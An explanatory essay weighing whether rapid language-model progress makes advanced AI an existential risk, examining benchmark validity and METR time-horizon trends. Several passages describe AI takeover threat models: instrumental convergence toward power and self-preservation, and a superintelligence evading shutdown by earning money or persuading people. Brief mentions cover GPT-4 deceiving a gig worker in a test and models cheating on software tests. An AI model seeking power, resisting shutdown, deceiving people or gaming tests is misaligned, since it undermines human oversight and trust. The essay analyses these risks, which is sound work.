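# Does Fast Progress in Language Models Make Advanced AI a Serious Existential Risk?

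## The argument and the terms it uses

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can answer questions, write essays and produce working code. Since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, many researchers have argued that these models are improving too fast. They say people may build AI that rivals human experts before anyone knows how to control it, which makes human extinction or a permanent loss of human power a serious possibility. Other researchers agree that progress is fast but think the risk is modest. Much of the two camps' current disagreement took shape in public within eleven weeks in spring 2023.

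### Spring 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced GPT-4 on 14 March. It reported that the model scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI also described GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. More than 1,100 people had signed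 when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and 27,565 had signed by 5 May.

The signatories argued that AI development was moving faster than planning for it. They described laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control", while planning on the scale that the technology deserved was not happening. The Future of Life Institute, whose staff had drafted the letter, added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it assumed AI able to compete with the best humans at almost any task would come "sooner than many expected", but allowed that it might be wrong. A six-month pause would be useless if control were impossible at any pace, and unnecessary if control were easy. The letter therefore assumed that people can solve the control problem but are not on course to do so in time.

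Geoffrey Hinton did not sign. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, the technique behind language models, and he left Google at the start of May to talk freely about the dangers. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In a television interview in March, he said he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less, according to Prakash's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023). DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he told the New York Times his old guess was 30 to 50 years or longer, so the exact figures are unreliable.

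Hinton's reasoning in the Times interview was extrapolation. Compare the systems of five years ago with those of today, he said, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". He wanted companies to stop scaling up until they understood whether they could control the result. He also had a second reason, which doesn't depend on the pace of progress. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a talk from the same week in which he pointed out that many copies of one model can run on different machines, and that whatever one copy learns is immediately available to the others. A person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only slowly and painfully. This second point still needs an answer even if one distrusts extrapolation from five years of progress.

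The last of the four events came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date or argument and does not mention speed, so a researcher who expected advanced AI in 2080 could have signed it in good conscience. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) comes closest to discussing speed when it quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, saying that it is "not too early to put guardrails in place", but this is a case for foresight that would also apply to a slow technology.

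### What the words mean

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. *Advanced AI* is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, which the models now in use do not. A system that could do the jobs of both a tax lawyer and a research chemist about as well as they do would qualify. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some versions of the argument involve superintelligence, but the basic version requires only advanced AI.

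*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. This definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord. It matters here because it includes a future in which people live comfortably but AI systems make every important decision and humans can never regain power. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition that counts only extinction, since most of the public debate is about that.

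People in this debate often confuse a system's *capability*, which is what it can do when it tries, with its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do when it is free to choose among the things it can do. The Future of Life Institute mentions a test that OpenAI documented, in which testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a gig worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The test is evidence that GPT-4 had the capability to deceive a person, but much weaker evidence of its propensity to do so, because the model acted on a prompt. To judge its propensity, one would want to know how often the model deceives people when nobody has steered it toward deception.

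*Control* is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, by whatever means. For example, in February 2024 Google found that the image generator in its Gemini model was producing historically inaccurate and biased pictures, and was able to take the feature offline. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

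*Alignment* means making a system's own aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. OpenAI measured one modest form of alignment in GPT-4 by having it and GPT-3.5 respond to 5,214 user prompts, then asking human raters which response was closer to what the user would have wanted. The raters preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts. A disaster of the kind at issue requires both alignment and control to fail, because a well-aligned system would be safe even under weak control, and good control can keep a badly aligned system harmless.

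### A claim about systems that do not exist yet

The signatories of the 2023 Statement were worried about "advanced, future AI systems", as the Center for AI Safety put it. They did not have to believe that GPT-4, which made reasoning errors, worked with a limited amount of text at a time and did not learn from experience, could take over anything. A frontier model can therefore be low-risk even if the claim about its successors is true, and years of safe use of today's models would not refute that claim. Similarly, a current model that lies or cheats in a test does not establish that a later one will escape correction.

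The claim is about the future and connects to present facts only through a chain of steps, but evidence can bear on each step. If no present fact could count for or against the claim, it would not deserve much attention.

### Five premises

1. Gains on tests reflect general ability that carries over to real work.
2. Growth in that ability will soon produce advanced AI.
3. Methods of control will not be ready by then.
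4. Advanced AI outside people's control could permanently disempower humanity.
5. The resulting probability is high enough to demand priority.

Nobody set out the argument in quite this form in 2023, but most of its parts appeared that year. The letter's signatories largely took premise 1 for granted. They wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and their footnote cites early experiments with GPT-4 and OpenAI's own technical report, in which OpenAI warned that the model fell short of people in many real situations. Hinton's extrapolation is an argument for premise 2. His demand that companies first find out whether they can control what they are scaling and the complaint about missing plans both fall under premise 3.

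He offered a mechanism for premise 4. He thought that a system that can set its own subgoals will find that more control is useful for almost anything else it is trying to do. Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with nearly any final goal, so a system may seek them whatever its designers wanted. The Statement asserts premise 5 by comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

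Premise 4 concerns AI that acts against people's intentions. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish this from accidents and from deliberate misuse, such as a small group using an AI system to design a pathogen. Misuse needs a separate argument because it could kill a great many people while the AI did exactly what its user asked, and it might happen well before advanced AI exists.

The speed of progress directly affects only two of the premises, those about when advanced AI arrives (premise 2) and how much time people have to prepare methods of control (premise 3). For premise 3, the speed of AI progress matters relative to the speed of work on control, because doubling both would leave the gap between the two fields, measured in capability, about the same.

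Fast progress does not help establish premise 1, because test scores can rise quickly when models become more capable in general or when developers get better at the tests, and we cannot tell which from the speed alone. Whether an uncontrolled system could disempower humanity depends on what it could do and what stands in its way. Fast progress may matter indirectly, by leaving hospitals, utilities and governments less time to strengthen their defences, but it does not settle the question. How high the probability must be before the risk should take priority is a judgement about values and trade-offs.

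A rough formula makes the limit visible:

risk = P(advanced AI arrives within some period) × P(control is not ready, if it arrives) × P(permanent disempowerment, if control is not ready)

The product of the last two factors is the *conditional risk*, the probability of existential catastrophe given that someone builds advanced AI. If the third factor is, for illustration, 1%, then even a reader who is certain that advanced AI will arrive in the period and that control will not be ready gets a total risk of 1%. If it is 50%, the same reader gets 50%. Fast progress alone cannot establish the conclusion, because two people who agree on every graph of AI progress can still differ fiftyfold in their estimates of the risk.

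### Fast progress, modest risk

People who hold the main opposing view accept the graphs and premise 1, often accept premise 2, and dispute premises 3 and 4. They point out that developers build a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can find and fix faults in a weaker model before the stronger one arrives. Developers also have a financial reason to do this, as Google had with Gemini, because a product that embarrasses its owner costs money. If methods of control improve along with the models, advanced AI can arrive soon and still be controlled.

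The risk also depends on adoption, because a model starts with only the access that people give it. Doing expert work in a test does not give a system control of a power grid. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023, in an article that Swoboda and colleagues examine, that even a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would have reason to preserve them until the whole economy could run without human labour. Such an economy is a long way off, and people could change course at many points before then. A system that escaped its developer's control would still face other people's security teams, the police, and AI systems working for the defenders.

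Swoboda and colleagues only partly accept this reasoning. They doubt any safeguard that starts to work only after superintelligence exists. A system that by definition plans and persuades far better than people could earn its own money on financial markets or talk people into helping it, and it is unlikely to wait for someone to switch it off. This is a good objection to relying on an off switch as a last resort, but it is less effective against the case for catching problems in the long series of weaker systems that come first.

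A bigger problem for the optimists is that their argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, concludes that people *are able* to prevent the catastrophe. The pause letter's signatories believed that too, or they would not have asked for a pause. The two camps disagree about whether people will act in time. Hinton thought competition made a halt unlikely, saying that nobody can stop Google competing with Microsoft or the United States competing with China. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the laboratories would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone. However, the institute's own precedent for a pause also supports the optimists. Scientists halted experiments on recombinant DNA, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 they agreed on rules for continuing the research safely. Biologists in the 1970s had less money at stake than today's AI companies do, though, and it is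 unclear how far the precedent applies to AI.

### Two other kinds of sceptic

People often confuse this position with two others. Some critics think the progress is largely an illusion created by hype and by tests that overstate the models' abilities. They reject premise 1 or premise 2, so they don't need to address the question of control. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that AI systems are growing more powerful whatever one calls them, and that nobody knows the upper limit. But these critics doubt that "more powerful" means much beyond higher test scores, so the reply rather assumes the point at issue, which only evidence from real work can settle.

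Others object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has made this objection, as did the journal Nature in a 2023 editorial. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has made it too, but she also doubts the risk itself, calling the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

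Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that warnings about catastrophic risk distract from present problems, and found little. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud. Their examples come from 2023 and 2024, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so an independent check would be welcome. If the warnings do crowd out other work, that would be a drawback of talking about the risk and should count when setting priorities under premise 5, but it would not change the size of the risk.

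## What exam and benchmark scores say about a model's ability

In 2023, the best-known evidence that language models were catching up with professionals was GPT-4's result on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. If a model could compete with lawyers, that would support premise 1. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 and placed it around the 90th percentile. But a percentile depends on the group of candidates it is based on, and OpenAI did not document which group it used.

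### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile ranking roughly matches a percentile chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is only around the 68th percentile. Some July candidates are also retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compares with first-time candidates alone and then with those who passed.

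| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

Among those who passed, he puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile in his summary and the 45th in his detailed results. The lower figure fits his other numbers better. By those numbers, about 30 in every 100 first-time candidates fail. GPT-4 outscores about 62, including all 30 who fail, so it outscores 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46%. GPT-4's answers are the same in every row of the table, and its percentile falls because the comparison leaves out weaker candidates.

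The written part makes up half of the exam and is closer to lawyers' daily work. GPT-4 did slightly worse on it than the average first-time candidate, and much worse than most people who went on to qualify. Martínez also doubted the written score because the graders had not followed the official procedure, but he did replicate the multiple-choice score.

His correction does much less to weaken the claim that progress was fast. By his method, GPT-3.5 would have been at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement to GPT-4 was still very large. But judging whether a model could work as a lawyer requires knowing its level of ability, not just how much it improved, and GPT-4's other results are a reason for caution in making that judgment. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 30 points out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest. That put it between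 the 6th and 12th percentile, a little below GPT-3.5. The same model got the highest possible mark in AP Biology, a combination of results that would be very strange in a person.

### Why an exam tells us more about a person

No More Marking points out in *What is the right way of assessing AI?* that a test score matters only for the inferences it allows. If a candidate sees the exam paper the night before, examiners disqualify her however good her answers are, because her score no longer shows that she could have answered other questions.

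A model has an advantage on a test if its training data included the questions or their answers, which is called *contamination*. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report signs of contamination in GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. When they gave it easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, it regularly solved those from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. The contests did not get harder that week, so GPT-4 had probably memorised at least part of the older solutions. It could also produce a link to the right contest from a problem's title alone, without internet access.

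To check its exams for contamination, OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched for them in the training data. It then removed the questions that matched, tested the model again and reported the lower of the two scores. This catches exact copies, but it may miss a question that appears in the training data with different names and numbers. The bar exam was probably less contaminated than most, because Narayanan and Kapoor infer that OpenAI's partners prepared a new one.

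A fresh exam still leaves the problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. A bar exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work, but it is useful because people who have the abilities it tests tend to have others it doesn't test. Someone who can apply a large body of law under time pressure has usually studied for years, and can probably also remember what a client told her last week, notice that a document is missing, and ask a colleague when the instructions make no sense. Examiners don't need to test these other abilities because almost every candidate has them.

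A language model reaches the same answers differently. It has absorbed so much text that it in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, as Martínez notes. A question that forces a person to reason may require only a small variation on something in the model's training data. There is also no particular reason to expect a model with the tested abilities to have the untested ones. The link between exam scores and competence is based on experience with people, so researchers have to establish it again for models. The linguist Emily Bender made this point about human exams in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor build on it.

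They add that exams mostly test what is easy to test. Examiners can grade knowledge of a subject with little effort and by the same standard for everyone, but they would struggle to grade the handling of a difficult negotiation that way. So professional exams give too much weight to knowledge, which favours language models because knowledge is what they are best at.

This is a good reason to treat exam scores as weak evidence of ability, but it does not show that the models lack it. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that GPT-4 relied on fairly shallow reasoning. They may have been right, but that is much harder to believe about the models of 2026.

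### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that models cannot recall the answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 98%.

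The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The correction explains very little of the rise, though. Even if half of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 50%, and the best model of July 2025 scored far below that.

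FrontierMath is decent evidence that models can solve hard problems they have not seen before. However, every problem has a definite answer, and a mathematician has already decided that it is worth solving and that a solution exists, which working mathematicians have to judge for themselves.

ARC-AGI-3 further reduces the advantages of memory. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, the non-profit ARC Prize, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and says humans can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

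The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task. A language model only takes in text or images and produces text, so the harness shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. The harness also determines how much of its earlier reasoning the model can still see. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they still fit. A chess player who forgot their analysis after each move, except for what they had written on a card, would play worse than usual, even if their notes were good.

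Memory mattered more here than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that reached 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The standard harness is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely even though only Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored on that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness matters, since retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score.

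The higher score may be more relevant to the argument about risk, though, because it is closer to the model's full capability and developers will normally give a model the software that makes it most useful. A low score in a bare harness offers little reassurance if a better harness already exists.

Astra also won efficiently. In the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. A program that tried moves at random until something worked would need far more. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected humans to stay ahead on this measure. Still, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. Developers also had six months to get used to the format, and some of the games are public, so the private ones were less unfamiliar in September than in March.

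### What broken questions do to a score

Even a benchmark built from real work can give misleading scores if its grading is poor. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 bugs from public software projects and uses automated tests to check whether each fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

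Taking 59.4% of 138 gives 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. A model that fixed every bug correctly, but never in the exact way the faulty tests require, would score about 84%. A model that was worse at programming but had memorised the published fixes could score higher. Because faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, the two errors can offset each other, and a score can look ordinary even when both are large.

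This matters most among the highest scores, where a few points separate the leading models and a large share of the unsolved problems may be broken. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The early rise in scores may well reflect real improvement, but we can learn very little from the last few points, including whether progress has stalled.

### The models of November 2026

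Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model first, with a score of 65. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

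The gains were uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on the company's index of coding agents, and a cheaper sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, lost three points, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. GPT-6.2 Astra also has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, meaning that it guesses 59% of the time when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Google has a similar problem. Its Gemini 4 Carbon led a related index of factual recall when it came out, but scored only 54 on a scale from -100 to +100, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports.

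Results from robotics are more favorable to premise 1. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, while its predecessor scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model has improved even on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. If so, skill gained elsewhere is carrying over to a quite different kind of task, as premise 1 predicts. But only Anthropic knows exactly what went into the training, so readers have to take this claim partly on trust.

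Tests of legal work have also moved beyond the bar exam. In Harvey LAB-AA, a model has to find the relevant facts across several documents and produce a piece of legal work that meets every requirement. A material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for that assignment to zero. This is much closer to a lawyer's job than answering multiple-choice questions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passes at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. That would make it the better model for the task, but it could still fail most of the assignments.

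Company comparisons also need some care. On another test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's score for its own model covered all 122 tasks, but the score for Fable 5.2 covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced it. This difference may not have changed the ranking, but it can't be ignored when the lead is only 5.5 points.

### Work without an answer key

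Benchmarks favour tasks that someone can specify precisely and grade automatically. They can therefore overstate what a model does in practice, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They can also understate it, because most benchmarks give a model little time and money. One way to avoid both problems is to give models questions that nobody has answered.

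Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős tests AI on 68 unsolved problems from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. On a fixed budget, AI solved two, or about 3%, compared with 97.6% on Tier 4. Some of the gap must come from the help a model gets when someone has chosen a problem with a known answer. But people have also failed to solve these open problems, and most mathematicians would be very pleased to solve two, so a low score here is compatible with great ability.

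The AI companies report more impressive results. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. In October 2026, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A Lean proof leaves little doubt about the logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is interesting.

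Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two open problems in black hole physics. Anthropic also says that its model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it in a form that a computer can check. The result is easy to verify, but somebody else had found the original proof.

One correct solution to an open problem is enough to show that a model can do more than repeat its training data, but measuring how often it succeeds requires knowing how many problems it tried. A fixed list like Epoch's provides that number. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a proof is either valid or not. Most research has no such test, so researchers have to judge for themselves whether they have learned anything.

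*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so their findings could not be looked up. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model can handle. Each question was given to an *agent*, a language model in a harness that lets it act on its own over many steps. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing for a top conference.

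Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering was fine. The agents repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers' collaborators had expected worse. Nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The agents failed because of poor research judgement. They started with sensible ideas, close to the original authors' own, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that none would, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

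The agents could ask an AI reviewer for feedback, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Many of its complaints matched those of the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed better experiments. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them, and these reviews don't show that models can already recognise good research but not produce it.

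Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would avoid this, and AI-written papers passed it at a workshop and a major conference in 2025. However, blind review is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in. Two careful reviews by people who know the subject are probably better evidence of research ability than one acceptance that may have been luck.

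A more serious limitation is the age of the models. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor scored 62.7% under the same conditions shortly afterward. The researchers plan to test later models on more papers, but until someone does, we don't know whether the result still holds.

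### How far premise 1 holds

By late 2026, language models did very well on private problems and on games without instructions, and they sometimes answered questions that nobody had answered before. They should have done badly on all three if developers had only become better at passing tests. That suspicion was reasonable in 2023, but the idea that progress is mostly an illusion is no longer credible.

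These results support a somewhat narrower claim than premise 1. The evidence is strong that ability carries over to new problems when somebody has stated the problem clearly and the answer can be checked reliably, which covers most of programming and mathematics and a fair amount of office work. There is little evidence that it carries over to work in which people also have to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good enough, and the best direct test so far was negative. An exam percentile adds almost nothing here, because its meaning depends on a link between knowledge and judgement that holds in people but may not hold in models.

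Advanced AI would need both kinds of ability. Within a year, better training may fix the agents' tendency to give up too early. But the problem may also last much longer, because models are easiest to train on tasks that a computer can grade, and computers cannot yet reliably grade research judgement. In that case, benchmark scores could keep rising quickly for some time while models remained poor at deciding what to work on.

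## How fast capability is growing and whether the growth will last

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress because they stop at 100%. GPT-6 Astra almost completed FrontierMath Tier 4, so that test can hardly measure further progress. Scores also make it hard to tell whether a step from 5% to 50% is larger than one from 50% to 95%. Testing premise 2, that growth in ability will soon produce advanced AI, requires a scale without a ceiling. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

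### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. Training a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, takes them about 45 minutes, while training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not distort much.

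METR then puts a model in a harness and has it attempt each task six times. Software grades the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and METR fits *H* and *β* to the results. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *H* is the 50% horizon. The value of *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

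The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 0.8. It is not an independent measurement, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limits. When a model gets better at very long tasks, its curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model has become no worse at anything.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the model's chance on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. On METR's older tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would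 often need much less time.

### From minutes to hours

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
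| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. The values for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

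People cite three doubling times for this series. The longest, 196 days or about seven months, comes from a line METR fitted to models from 2019 to 2025. When METR used only models released since 2024, it got 109 days, which people usually round to four months. It then expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, doubling the number that take people at least eight hours, and got 89 days for models released since 2024.

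The last two calculations differ because of new tasks rather than better models. The new tasks roughly halved the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17. Four months is a safer summary of the recent pace than 89 days, because METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure and only 11 models in the new set advanced the frontier when they came out.

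### What the doubling times would imply

The following example is arithmetic, not a forecast. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts a working month as 167 hours. Reaching a horizon of that length from Mythos Preview's 16 hours would take 3.4 doublings. One could also start from its 80% horizon, for which 3.1 hours is a reasonable figure.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
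| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 5.75 | 23 months | 40 months |

Counting from spring 2026, these dates run from summer 2027 to summer 2029. The choice of success rate affects the date about as much as the choice of trend does. Even at the end of this period, the models would be doing month-long software tasks with clear instructions, which is much less than doing most intellectual work.

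In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says a 50% success rate is far too low a bar. He would rather see the horizon measured at 95% or 99%, since unreliability has been the main problem with these models. If the two figures for Mythos Preview are right, the same curve would put its 95% horizon at only about half an hour. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. It also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If that holds at higher success rates, using Marcus's stricter bar would delay the dates without changing the trend. The delay could still be several years for work in which errors have serious consequences.

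### Too few long tasks

A good estimate requires both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it cannot. By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models could not do. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The apparent jump in early 2026 may therefore have been partly luck.

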